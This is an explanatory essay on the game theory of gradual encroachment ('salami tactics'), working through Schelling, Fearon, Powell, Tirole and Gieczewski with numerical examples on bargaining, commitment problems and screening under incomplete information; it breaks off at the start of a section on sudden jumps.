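# The game theory of gradual resource grabs when one side lacks information

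## Gradual encroachment and the game theory needed to study it

Gradual encroachment is a way of winning a large prize through a series of small gains, each too small for the other player to fight over. *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski 2023) gives the examples of China's island-building in the South China Sea, the building of settlements in the West Bank, and an employer who keeps giving a worker tasks under threat of dismissal. Game theorists treat such contests as bargaining between an encroacher, who takes the small gains, or slices, and a defender, who must either accept each loss or start a damaging fight. The fight may be a war, a resignation, or a regulator's order to close a factory. Much depends on whether the defender knows how far the encroacher means to go and whether the encroacher knows how much the defender will tolerate.

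Gradual encroachment is commonly called salami tactics. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the name to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to cut away their own parties piece by piece. The economist Thomas Schelling brought the idea into the theory of strategy. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he illustrates it with a child who has been told not to go into the water. The child sits at the edge with its feet in. Nobody objects, so it stands up, which gets no more of it wet. It walks around at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, and soon its parents are shouting at it to stay where they can see it.

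Schelling's explanation is that commitments have vague limits. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, so every commitment has a threshold below which it does not operate, and usually nobody can say exactly where it is. An encroacher can look for the threshold by stopping a convoy, for example. It can call the incident a mistake if it meets resistance and otherwise continue, having set a precedent. "Salami tactics do not always work," Schelling adds, and he thought the Soviet Union had misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba. He advised defenders who cannot draw a precise line to get a reputation for being unreasonable now and then, so that the gaps in their commitments look less tempting.

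### What makes a contest incremental

Slicing is possible only if the contest runs over many rounds, the prize can be divided finely, and responding costs the defender more than any one slice is worth. If the whole prize is worth 1, each slice is worth 0.05, and undoing a slice costs 0.1, a defender who weighs each slice separately never responds and has nothing left after twenty slices.

In Maass's model, a defender who looks ahead accepts a loss when retaliating would cost more than the present and future influence it expects to save. Suppose each slice is worth 0.05 and retaliating costs 0.1. If the defender sees an even chance that this slice will lead to three more, and believes that resisting now would prevent them, it expects to save 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.125. It therefore fights, even though this slice alone is worth less than the cost of retaliating. If the chance of further slices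 is only one in four, the expected saving drops to 0.0875 and the defender lets the slice go. This is why encroachers try hard to look modest, declaring that their aims are limited or that a patrol strayed by accident.

One side usually takes a slice as a fait accompli, a gain made without asking, which the other side must accept or suffer losses to reverse. The order of moves matters because once one side has built a fort, for example, the defender has to start the confrontation. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of the political scientist's book on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, small seizures of this kind are now the main form of conquest.

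Many bargaining models have the encroacher make a demand instead, which the defender grants or refuses. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) treat demanding and taking as the same thing. One player names a division, and the other either appeases (accepts the loss to avoid a fight now) or goes to war. Maass thinks the demand-and-concession framing suits salami tactics badly. Who is right depends on what the fight decides. If the fight is over the entire prize, it hardly matters whether the encroacher asked first. If the defender can only try to restore what it had before the seizure, it matters a good deal whether the seizure can be reversed.

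### The fight as a costly lottery

Most of the theory assumes that a fight settles who gets the whole prize. The standard version comes from international relations, where *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) models war as a lottery that is costly to both sides. Let x be the encroacher's share of the prize, between 0 and 1, so that the defender keeps 1 − x. If they fight, the encroacher wins the whole prize with probability p, and otherwise the defender does. Fighting costs the encroacher e and the defender d, both in the same units as the prize. Because these costs are relative to how much each player values the prize, a player who cares little about it has a high cost even if there is little fighting.

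On average, then, fighting gives the encroacher p − e and the defender 1 − p − d. The encroacher prefers any share above p − e to a fight, and the defender prefers any division that leaves the encroacher less than p + d. The shares between those two numbers form the bargaining range, whose width is the sum of the two costs. With p = 0.5 and a cost of 0.1 to each side, a fight is worth 0.4 to either player, and both prefer any split that gives the encroacher between 0.4 and 0.6. The upper end of the range is the defender's limit, the largest loss it will accept rather than fight.

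Now suppose the encroacher starts at 0.5 and takes slices of 0.01. After ten slices it holds 0.6, and the defender is just willing to accept the remaining 0.4, because a fight is worth 0.4 to it. An eleventh slice would leave the defender with 0.39, so it would fight. In this model the defender fights once the total taken passes 0.6, however small the latest slice is. An encroacher that knows this limit therefore gains nothing by slicing, and can reach 0.6 sooner in one move. Fearon shows that this is what happens under complete information, and that nobody fights. There are two possible explanations for why anyone slices. Each gain may make the encroacher stronger in the next round, as in Fearon's 1996 model, or someone may lack information.

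The bargaining range rests on three assumptions: there is one true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it; the players do not enjoy gambling for its own sake; and the prize is divisible. Fearon regards none of these as demanding. Princes used to buy, sell and partition land, and if a prize cannot be divided, the players can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have done with construction contracts. Two further simplifications are probably less realistic. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the basic model treats each side as a single mind free of misperception, and that war ends the game.

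### Fearon's puzzle

Fearon argued in 1995 that the usual answers don't explain why anybody fights when a fight destroys 0.2 of the prize and a range of better settlements always exists. It isn't enough that each side expected to gain more than it lost, because the two values of fighting add up to 1 − e − d, which is less than the whole prize, so the players could always have shared out the difference. The lack of a world government to stop wars explains why states are free to fight, but not why they don't settle.

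Miscalculation seems a more promising explanation, but it must account for why a player who is unsure of the other's limit doesn't simply ask. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not ask London and St Petersburg what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. He answers that they could not have believed the reply. If a stern announcement led an encroacher to take less, every defender would make one, resolute or not, and the encroacher would learn nothing from it. A signal is informative only if sending it requires a sacrifice that a less determined player would not make. Mobilising troops is an example, and it can itself bring war closer.

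One solution to the puzzle is private information, meaning something a player knows about itself and the other does not, together with a motive to misrepresent it. Another is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them would later break it. For example, even when both sides are fully informed, a defender may refuse to give up a strategic hill for peace because whoever holds the hill can demand the valley next year. Fearon also allows that some prizes cannot be divided, though he finds this less convincing as a cause of war.

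### What a player may not know

"Lack of information" covers several different situations, and the predictions change from one to the next.

If p stays at 0.5 and the defender's cost of fighting is either 0.1 or 0.2, its limit is either 0.6 or 0.7. An encroacher that doesn't know which limit it faces must weigh a bigger grab against a higher risk of war, and it may rationally take the risk. An even split would be safe, because it gives the defender 0.5, which is more than it would get by fighting, whatever its cost. Baliga and Sjöström show more generally that when only preferences are private, dividing the prize in proportion to strength satisfies everyone, and a mediator who proposed that division would get it accepted. Fights over an unknown limit happen because the encroacher is free to grab first and see how the defender responds.

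Ignorance of the defender's strength is a greater obstacle to peace. Suppose the defender knows whether its chance of winning a war is 0.9 or 0.1, while the encroacher thinks the two equally likely. If war costs each side 0.1, a strong defender will not take less than 0.8. The encroacher puts its own chance of winning at one half, so it will not take less than 0.4. These minimum shares add up to 1.2, more than the whole resource, so no single split can satisfy both. A strong defender cannot prove its strength just by declaring it, because a weak one would say the same things. The strong one's willingness to risk a war for a larger share sets it apart. That is why, as Baliga and Sjöström report, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when strength is private information, even if the players can sign binding treaties.

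When the encroacher's aims are unknown, the defender can see the slice being taken but not whether the encroacher will be content with it. In the earlier calculation, the defender switches from accepting the loss to fighting when its estimate of the chance that the encroacher will want more rises from one in four to one in two. Doubt about aims is easy to confuse with a commitment problem. A commitment problem would remain even if the defender knew the encroacher's aims, because an encroacher with no hidden ambition may still be unable to promise that it will not use the strength it is about to gain.

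A player's limits, aims and strengths are in place before the contest starts. A defender may also be unsure what the other player has just done, because it sees the action only through a noisy signal. Economists call this imperfect monitoring. For example, a defender may not know whether a new installation on an island is civilian or military, or how much a factory will emit. Wolitzky (2023), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, shows that imperfect monitoring can lead to fights even when each player knows exactly what the other wants, and remarks that none of Fearon's explanations seems to apply. If the defender always gave the benefit of the doubt, the other player would grab more, so the defender has to fight sometimes.

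The remedies therefore differ. A fact about a player stays the same from round to round, so others can gradually infer it from what the player accepts and refuses. Wolitzky's model has no such fact to discover, and a more precise signal lowers the risk of conflict instead. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) reports a similar result for military build-ups. When a state's investment in arms is fully visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. But if the investment can go unseen, the state may be tempted to present its new power as a fait accompli, and a rival who knows this may attack without conclusive evidence.

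### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

Game theorists model private information by giving each player a type, which stands for the facts that only that player knows. The other player knows only how likely each type is. The defender with a limit of 0.6 is one type (tough), and the defender with a limit of 0.7 is another (soft). A belief is the probability a player assigns to each of the other player's types. For example, an encroacher may believe that tough and soft are equally likely.

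Bayes' rule gives the amount a belief should change with evidence. Suppose soft defenders always let a stray patrol pass and tough ones let it pass one time in four. An encroacher that began at even odds and sees its patrol pass should now put the chance of a soft defender at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. Learning a player's type by making moves that some types tolerate and others resist is called screening.

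The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives next period's payoff relative to today's. At δ = 0.9, a slice worth 0.05 in every period from now on is worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 today; at δ = 0.5, it is worth only 0.1. Small permanent losses can therefore add up to a large loss for a patient player. In the many-round version of Fearon's model, the winner of a war keeps the prize for good but each side bears the costs of war only once, so the defender's limit becomes p + d(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 and the costs used above, the limit falls from 0.6 to 0.51.

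The usual standard for a solution is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each player's strategy must be a best reply at every point in the game, given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The first requirement rules out empty threats. For example, a defender cannot deter a grab of 0.55 by threatening to fight over it, because once the grab happens, the defender would rather keep the remaining 0.45 than fight for a payoff of 0.4.

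The second ties beliefs to behaviour, as the patrol example shows. In a single-round version, the encroacher can make one grab after its patrol has passed or been turned back. If it thinks the defender is equally likely to be soft or tough, it does best to take 0.6 of the prize, which both types accept. Taking 0.7 would bring it only 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55 on average, because the tough type would fight. Once it puts the chance of a soft defender at 0.8, taking 0.7 is worth 0.64 on average, so it does that instead. But a soft defender can foresee this. By turning the patrol back, it could pass for tough and keep 0.4 of the prize instead of 0.3. Unless turning patrols back is expensive, it will therefore not always let them through, and the encroacher was wrong to assume that it would.

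## Why encroachment is gradual even when both sides know everything

An encroacher that knows exactly how much the defender will tolerate doesn't need to test the limit. In the simple model, it takes everything up to that limit in one move and stops. But it may still have a reason to take a little at a time if each gain makes it stronger. A conquered province supplies taxes and recruits, and a firm with a larger market share can better survive a price war. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models such contests with no hidden limits, aims or moves, so it shows how much gradual encroachment happens when neither side lacks information.

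### A game in which territory is strength

Two states repeatedly divide a territory of size 1. In each round the encroacher imposes a new division as a fait accompli, and the defender accepts it or goes to war. A war ends the game, and the winner keeps the whole territory for good. The encroacher's chance of winning, p, depends on the share it held before its latest grab. Fearon's reasoning is that the encroacher needs time to turn new land into soldiers, so a defender who strikes at once meets a weaker opponent than one who waits a round.

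As before, d is the defender's cost of war, which it pays once, and δ is the discount factor. Holding the whole territory for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ = 0.9. Suppose the encroacher held a share y last round and now takes x. If the defender fights, it can expect

(1 − p(y)) / (1 − δ) − d.

If it accepts, it gets 1 − x this round. Next round the encroacher will again take as much as it can without provoking a war, so the defender can count on what a war would then be worth, at the new odds, and on nothing more. Accepting is therefore worth

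(1 − x) + δ [ (1 − p(x)) / (1 − δ) − d ].

The encroacher chooses the x that makes the two amounts equal. Rearranging gives the rule for every demand:

(1 − δ)x + δp(x) = p(y) + d(1 − δ)².

In the simplest case p(x) = x, so a state with 60 per cent of the land wins a war with probability 0.6. The rule then simplifies to x = y + d(1 − δ)², and every slice is the same size. Suppose war reduces the defender's payoff by 1, which is what the whole territory yields in one round, and δ is 0.9. Each slice is then 0.01. At an even split, war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the defender. If it accepts the loss of 0.01, it gets 0.49 now and expects 3.9 from the next round on, for a discounted total that is also 4. If the encroacher had grabbed 0.1 instead, accepting would have been worth only 3.1, and the defender would have fought.

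At this pace the encroacher needs 50 rounds to get from half to everything. (The end should really come a little sooner than Fearon's formula implies. Once the defender is down to a tenth, war is worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to it, so it may as well give up the rest, and the encroacher can take the last tenth in round 41.)

A defender with an even chance of winning at the start has a total payoff of 4 whether it fights then or gives way gradually until it is eliminated. The payoffs are equal because, at δ = 0.9, a loss forty rounds away counts about 1.5 per cent as much as a loss today. If war would also reduce the encroacher's payoff by 1, the encroacher gets 4 from fighting at the outset and 6 from taking the resource gradually. Peace therefore raises the combined payoff by 2, all of which goes to the encroacher, the side that makes the demands.

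### Why patience makes the slices thinner

The factor (1 − δ) appears twice in the size of the slice, for different reasons. First, as in the simple model, a defender bears the cost of a war only once, so a patient defender fears it less. Second, a patient defender cares more that today's loss will worsen its odds in every later round.

Fearon separates the two effects by considering a case where territory doesn't affect strength. The encroacher would then take d(1 − δ) = 0.1 in a single move, going from 0.5 to 0.6, and stop. When territory does affect strength, the encroacher needs 1/(1 − δ) = 10 rounds to reach 0.6, and then keeps going. So a defender who knows that each loss weakens it resists harder at every step, but in this example loses all its territory instead of 0.1. With δ = 0.99, each slice would be only 0.0001.

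Economists often study what happens as δ approaches 1, because offers can follow one another very quickly. Fearon warns against doing this automatically here, because a round must also be long enough for the encroacher to turn new land into military strength.

### The tipping point

Much depends on how strongly a state's chance of winning a war responds to its share of the territory, x. Fearon sets this chance at p(x) = ½ + b(x − ½), kept between 0 and 1, where b is the slope. With b = 0.5, a state with hardly any land left still wins about one war in four, which international relations scholars call defence dominance. They call it offence dominance when b is above 1, because a small gain in land then raises the chance of winning more than proportionally.

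The division stops moving when the defender is equally happy to fight or to live with its share for ever. This happens at

x* = ½ + d(1 − δ)/(1 − b).

With b = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, x* is 0.7. At that point the defender holds 0.3 and would win a war with probability 0.4, so a war is worth 4 − 1 = 3 to it, the same as keeping 0.3 forever. An encroacher that starts at 0.5 takes one-eleventh of the remaining gap to 0.7 each round, which is about 0.018 in the first round and slightly less in each later one. An encroacher that starts at 0.9 has to give land back, because the defender would rather fight than keep only 0.1.

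With b = 1.5 the formula gives 0.3, and this division is a tipping point. If the encroacher holds exactly 0.3, the division doesn't change. If it holds 0.31, it takes slices that grow by about 3 per cent a round until it has everything. If it holds 0.29, the defender's odds in a war are so good that the encroacher must keep making concessions to avoid being attacked, until it has only 0.1. It keeps that much only because the defender would lose as much in a war to seize it as the land is worth. A defender facing an encroacher at 0.31 could therefore reverse the process if it somehow won back 0.02.

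The encroacher's final share, for d = 1 and δ = 0.9, is as follows.

| Starting share | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

Fearon argues that under defence dominance, a retreating defender loses land faster than strength. What it has left becomes less and less attractive compared with what it could win by fighting, so it grows more willing to fight. Under offence dominance, it loses strength faster than land, so each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. He suggests that periods of offence-dominant technology should leave fewer and larger states, though he admits that this stretches a model with only two states.

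### Who makes the demands

So far only the encroacher has proposed divisions. Fearon shows that this matters less than one might expect. He considers peaceful paths that move in only one direction, under any bargaining procedure that lets either side choose to fight in any round. These paths lead to a roughly equal division under defence dominance, unless the starting point is extreme. Under offence dominance, a lopsided start leads to the elimination or near-elimination of the weaker side. The result requires each state to be dissatisfied with some divisions, meaning it would rather fight than live with them for ever.

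The exception is p(x) = x. War then offers each side, on average, the share it already holds minus the cost of fighting, so neither is ever dissatisfied. The encroacher goes from holding half to holding everything only because it can take first and leave the defender to respond. If both sides named their demands at the same moment, and incompatible demands meant war, almost any slow-moving path could be an equilibrium, including one on which nothing changes. The formula d(1 − δ)² therefore describes the case in which it matters most whether the encroacher can take more without the defender's prior agreement.

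Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies a game in which both players can make demands and each round's division becomes the next round's status quo. In each round, either player may pay a small cost to commit to a demand of half or more. Incompatible commitments destroy that round's surplus, and if neither player commits, they repeat the last division. Pei constructs equilibria in which patient players with low commitment costs both demand exactly half in almost every round. These equilibria depend on precedent, because if past divisions did not affect the status quo, a player who committed would always demand everything. But neither player can eliminate the other in this game, and it also has wasteful equilibria, so Pei's result shows only that equal sharing can last.

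### Lumps, jumps and war

Peace in Fearon's game depends on the encroacher always finding a gain small enough for the defender to accept. It may not find one if the prize can't be divided finely. In the earlier example, with p(x) = x and an even split, suppose the smallest thing the encroacher can seize is an island worth 0.02. The defender would fight for it, since accepting the loss is worth 3.9 and war is worth 4. The encroacher would rather keep its half, worth 5, than fight a war worth 4, so it leaves the island alone and the status quo holds.

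If one side is dissatisfied with the status quo, however, lumps can lead to war, and if the players are patient enough, lumps of any size do. Fearon concludes that in this case rough equality is stable, moderate inequality is dangerous, and extreme inequality is peaceful.

A jump in the odds of winning can cause the same problem when the land is perfectly divisible. Suppose a river divides the territory in half and each state holds one side. The encroacher has the better army and would win a war with probability 0.65. With any foothold on the far bank, it would be certain to win. If war costs each side 1 and δ = 0.9, a war now is worth 5.5 to the encroacher and 2.5 to the defender. The encroacher won't settle for half the territory, which is worth only 5. Both would prefer a permanent 60–40 split to war, since it is worth 6 to the encroacher and 4 to the defender. But that split would require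 the defender to let the encroacher across the river, and the defender could then expect nothing from the next round on. So they fight, even though both have complete information.

With these numbers, a smaller jump on crossing the river, from 0.65 to 0.68, would also be enough, and Fearon finds that any jump will do if the players are patient enough. His real-world example of such strategic territory is the Golan Heights.

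### Powell's general condition

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in three situations that Fearon had described separately: a state that expects to grow weaker attacks while it is still strong, a state attacks because striking first brings an advantage, or two states fight over something that confers power. In each, a large, rapid shift in power creates a commitment problem.

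Call the amount a player can secure by fighting its war value. Powell shows that a peaceful settlement must fail if

δ × (encroacher's war value next round) − (its war value now) > (value of the whole prize) − (both war values now).

The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side measures what peace would save. In the river example, the encroacher's war value rises from 5.5 to 9, so the left side is 0.9 × 9 − 5.5 = 2.6. The right side is 10 − 8 = 2. Because the shift is larger than the savings, the encroacher cannot credibly promise the defender enough to make up for it. Meeting this condition guarantees war however the players share the savings from peace. A jump to 0.68 would not meet it, but would still cause war in Fearon's game because the encroacher takes all the savings there, leaving the defender nothing to offset the shift.

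Powell also doubts that very small jumps matter in practice. In Fearon's version, the losses from war all fall in a single round, so they hardly matter to a very patient player. Powell instead assumes that war permanently destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. Any jump can still cause war if the dissatisfied side makes the demands. If the other side makes them and war destroys a fifth of the prize, the jump in the odds must be at least 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to cause war. Few rivers or ridges can shift the odds that much. The same threshold applies in his versions of the other two situations, to a coming shift in the balance of power and to the total advantage of striking first.

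He also treats indivisible prizes as a commitment problem. The players could always draw lots with the same odds that a war would give them, but the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

Powell objects more broadly to models in which only missing information can cause war. In these models, a defender with full information always prefers to appease, however much it must concede. He thinks this gives a strange picture of 1939. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government became surer of what Hitler wanted and less willing to let him have it. On Powell's reading, Britain and Germany would have fought sooner or later even if each had had full information about the other.

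### Paying by instalments

A defender may pay an encroacher in money instead of land, but money buys weapons too. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, show that the defender can escape the trap by spreading the payments over time. A single large payment generally achieves nothing, since the encroacher can take it and attack anyway. A stream of payments can keep the peace, because an encroacher that attacks loses the rest. The payments rise as the encroacher grows stronger, and may level off if each increase adds less to its strength than the last. As in Fearon's game, peace depends on the encroacher's expected payoff from war not jumping suddenly.

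It can also fail if the players are risk-averse, so that each further loss hurts more than the one before. In Schwarz and Sonin's example, war would always bring the encroacher 2 more per period than it currently receives, so payments would have to keep growing, and the defender does better to fight early. Fearon's game stays peaceful even with risk-averse players, probably because war there is an all-or-nothing gamble, which such players dislike. In Schwarz and Sonin's example, the outcome of war is certain, and fighting stops the defender's losses from growing.

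They also show that an encroacher can break a large threat into smaller ones. If war would hurt both sides, a threat of all-out war is empty, but the encroacher may be able to take a visible step that carries, say, a one in ten chance of war. If it would lose 2 a year from war and gain 1 a year from tribute, running the risk to keep the tribute is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 a year, which is better than getting nothing. They illustrate this with the Chevalier d'Éon, a French diplomat in London who held secret papers about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. Publishing them would have ruined d'Éon as well as the king, so the French court scoffed at the threat. D'Éon then published a pamphlet with a few scraps and hints, and received an allowance. In this version of the game, however, almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium, and in some equilibria the encroacher runs the risk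 of war every few years.

### Why so many power shifts end peacefully

If large, fast shifts in power cause wars, there should be more wars than there are. In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell concedes that a shift larger than all the losses peace would avoid looks suspiciously large. States choose how much to spend on arms, and one that is falling behind can usually make up part of the difference. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't reassure its rival by limiting its own future strength. States sometimes do this by creating demilitarised zones or giving up weapons programmes.

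Arming also costs money, which Fearon's game leaves out. Powell had already pointed out in 2006 that a state may prefer war to the expense of deterring an enemy forever. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that this expense might drive the United States to war with the Soviet Union.

Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, assume that a rising state must pay for each increase in its strength. They find that even a slow shift can then cause a war if it goes on long enough. To keep the peace, the declining state has to compensate its rival for the cost of arming each round, and the total can exceed the cost of fighting immediately. But the same conditions also allow a "grand bargain", in which the declining state concedes more than it has to, the rising state stops arming, and the threat of war enforces the deal.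 They interpret the Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907 as such a bargain, reached after decades of small British concessions in Central Asia. Since war and the bargain are both equilibria, the model does not predict which will happen, and this may help explain why fast-growing powers so often rise without a war.

### What full information cannot explain

In Fearon's game with continuous odds, the encroacher always takes exactly as much as the defender will tolerate. It never tests the defender, bluffs or goes too far, and the defender never fights. War can occur if the resource comes in lumps or the odds jump, but both sides see it coming and neither has made a mistake. This is hard to reconcile with Schelling's account, in which encroachers probe for a threshold and sometimes misjudge it. Fearon recognised that private information could add a risk of war to his model, but he doubted that it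 would produce anything new to bargaining theorists.

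## When the encroacher does not know the defender's limit

A real encroacher usually has to guess the defender's limit. An employer doesn't know what other job a worker could get, and a government doesn't know how much its neighbour dreads a war. In the standard model, the encroacher doesn't test the limit by starting low and gradually taking more, as Schelling's child does at the water's edge, but a small change to the assumptions is enough to make it do so.

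### A single demand

Suppose first that the encroacher makes one demand, x, and the defender accepts or fights. Here x is an amount, such as the extra work an employer asks for, and not a share of the prize, so it can exceed 1. A fight is worth zero to the encroacher. The encroacher doesn't know the defender's limit, but it knows the probability F(x) that the limit lies below x. It therefore chooses x to maximise

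x(1 − F(x)),

which is the size of the demand times the chance that the defender accepts it.

Suppose the defender's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 1.2. A demand of 0.2 is safe and brings in 0.2. The best demand is 0.6, which succeeds with probability 0.6 and so brings in 0.36 on average, while demands of 0.5 and 0.7 each bring in 0.35. At a demand of 0.6, 40 per cent of defenders fight, although all of them would have accepted 0.2 and the encroacher would have preferred that to a fight.

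The encroacher stops at 0.6 because the gain from asking for slightly more equals the loss there. If it asks for a small amount v more, it gains v from each of the 60 per cent of defenders who still accept, or 0.6v overall. But it also pushes a further fraction v of defenders over their limit and loses 0.6 on each, which is also 0.6v overall.

Fights occur because the defender's possible limits vary so widely. If the limits ranged only from 0.6 to 0.8, with the same average of 0.7, the encroacher would demand 0.6 and no defender would fight.

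### Why the second demand is no larger than the first

In the repeated game, if the defender accepts, the relationship continues and the encroacher can make a new demand. If the defender fights, the relationship ends for good. A defender that accepts 0.6 reveals that its limit is between 0.6 and 1.2, or 0.9 on average, so asking for more looks tempting. Thucydides has Pericles warn the Athenians that if they give in, "you will immediately be confronted with some greater demand."

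*From Bottom of the Barrel to Cream of the Crop* (Tirole, 2016) found that the encroacher has no reason to raise its demand after the first round. For example, among 100 defenders with evenly spaced limits, 60 might accept a demand of 0.6, which brings in 36 per round, while 50 might accept 0.7, which brings in 35. After the first round the 40 least tolerant defenders have left, but they would have refused 0.7 as well, so their departure changes neither total. The encroacher learns that the remaining defenders are tolerant, but it had already allowed for that when it chose 0.6. It therefore keeps demanding 0.6, all the fighting happens in the first round, and the other 60 defenders give up 0.6 every round.

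This argument treats defenders as if they looked only at the current round. Gieczewski sketches why the result also holds for defenders who look ahead, in a game with a known last round:

- Demands can't fall over time. Suppose that in a two-round game the encroacher demands 0.8 and defenders with a discount factor of 0.9 expect it to ask for only 0.6 next. Those whose limit is above the discounted average, (0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6)/1.9 ≈ 0.71, would stay. But then everybody left in the second round would tolerate 0.71, and the encroacher would have no reason to ask for as little as 0.6.
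- If demands never fall, a defender gains nothing by putting up with a demand above its limit, because nothing better is coming. It leaves as soon as the demand passes its limit.
- Defenders therefore respond to each demand as if it were the only one, and no sequence of demands can beat repeating the best single demand.

An encroacher that is at least as patient as the defender would gain nothing from being able to commit to its future demands. If the defender is more patient, commitment would help the encroacher, because it could make harsh demands early and keep the defender from leaving by promising to be lenient later. Without the ability to commit, it makes the same demand in every round.

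*Taxing Identity* (Saleh and Tirole, 2021) tested the prediction on the poll tax that Egypt's rulers levied on non-Muslims after the Arab conquest of 641. A Copt could escape the tax by converting to Islam but could not convert back, because apostasy carried the death penalty. If the rulers had wanted only revenue, nearly all the conversions and tax rises should have come early. But both continued after the first two decades, though they became rarer.

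Saleh and Tirole conclude that some rulers wanted converts as well as money. They compared 65 caliphs and counted as pious those not known for drinking alcohol. Pious caliphs were 29 per cent more likely to raise the poll tax and 26 per cent more likely to set off a wave of conversions. The encroacher's single cut is final only while its aims stay the same, because in Saleh and Tirole's model a ruler who is keener on conversion than every predecessor makes another cut.

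### Going back on a deal

In diplomacy, one side often fears that accepting an agreement will signal weakness and lead the other side to abandon it. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay 2013) models this possibility. If the defender accepts the encroacher's demand, the encroacher can keep to the deal, or withdraw it and make a second, final demand one round later.

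In the earlier contest, a tough defender has a limit of 0.6 and a soft one a limit of 0.7. In a single round, the encroacher risks demanding 0.7 if it puts the chance of a soft defender above two-thirds. If it puts the chance at 0.8, it demands 0.7, which a soft defender accepts and a tough one fights. If the demand is accepted, the encroacher knows that it faces a soft defender. But 0.7 is already the most that a soft defender will bear, so the encroacher would gain nothing by reopening the deal. Fey and colleagues find the same when limits vary continuously. They add that it would be hard to tell from real negotiations whether offers are binding, since nobody would withdraw one even if they could.

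The freedom to renege makes modest demands less credible. With a discount factor of 0.9, an encroacher that expects 0.7 next round will withdraw any deal that gives it less than 0.63 now. In some equilibria, even a soft defender refuses a demand of 0.55 because it expects the encroacher to withdraw the deal. It would get 0.3 by fighting at once, but only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 from a worse deal a round later. If delay doesn't reduce payoffs, there are also equilibria in which every defender fights.

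Fey and colleagues also consider the case where deals are binding but the encroacher can make another demand after a refusal. With a discount factor of 0.95, the encroacher first asks for 0.715, slightly more than a soft defender's limit, because a defender that refuses must wait a round to fight. Soft defenders accept half the time. After a refusal, the encroacher asks for 0.7, which the remaining soft defenders accept, while the tough ones fight. If the defender can start the fight immediately, the outcome is the same as in the single-round game.

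### How small shocks bring slicing back

Tirole's basic model assumes that each defender's limit is fixed. In Gieczewski's model, a small, passing shock makes each demand slightly easier or harder to accept. For example, a task may turn out harder than the employer expected, or a worker may get a slightly better offer elsewhere. The shocks average zero and never exceed some size η. The defender knows the current shock when it decides, but the encroacher has to make its demand without knowing the shock. If the defender cares only about the current round and the game has no last round, these shocks lead the encroacher to keep raising its demand until a fight is certain, however small η is.

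Suppose that the defenders with limits below 0.6 have gone, that the remaining limits are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.2, and that shocks are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05. A demand of 0.55 is safe, because even the least tolerant defender accepts it after the worst possible shock. A demand of 0.55 + v for one round provokes a fight only if the defender's limit is within v of 0.6 and the shock is within v of its worst value. Each has a probability proportional to v, so the chance of both is proportional to v², while the encroacher's gain is v.

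With a discount factor of 0.9, an encroacher who loses the defender forgoes about 5.5, the present value of receiving 0.55 in every round.

| Extra demand, v | Chance of a fight | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 120,000 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,200 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 300 | 0.018 |
| 0.03 | 1 in 133 | 0.041 |

An extra 0.01 is clearly worth the risk and an extra 0.03 is not. Without shocks, raising the demand from 0.6 to 0.61 for one round would drive away one defender in sixty and cause an expected loss of 0.1.

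A single small push does little harm, but the encroacher keeps pushing. Eventually the defenders with limits just above 0.6 meet a bad shock and leave. The lowest remaining limit is then probably a little higher, so another small push becomes worthwhile. Escalation can't settle at any level below the highest limits. If it did, nearly every defender who might leave at that level would eventually be gone, and the risk from one more small push would shrink towards zero while the gain stayed the same.

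Unlike in Fearon's 1996 game, the slices don't weaken the defender, and it finally fights.

The fight may be a very long time coming. For a defender who cares only about the current round, Gieczewski derives an approximate chance of a fight in each round, assuming evenly spread shocks that the encroacher learns about once the round is over:

ηh(1 − δ)² / (hθ − δ)².

Here θ is the lowest limit left, δ is the encroacher's discount factor, and h measures how densely the remaining defenders cluster just above θ. In the example with limits from 0.2 to 1.2, h is 2.5 when θ reaches 0.8. With η = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, the chance of a fight at that point is about 1 in 1,000 per round, and it falls below 1 in 6,000 by the time θ reaches 1.0. A fight that is certain in the long run can therefore take thousands of rounds to occur, and many real relationships would end for some other reason first.

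### Slow escalation and sudden jumps

When defenders' limits are spread evenly, the encroacher takes one large portion at the start and then small ones. If defenders instead fall into distinct groups, quiet periods can end in a crisis.

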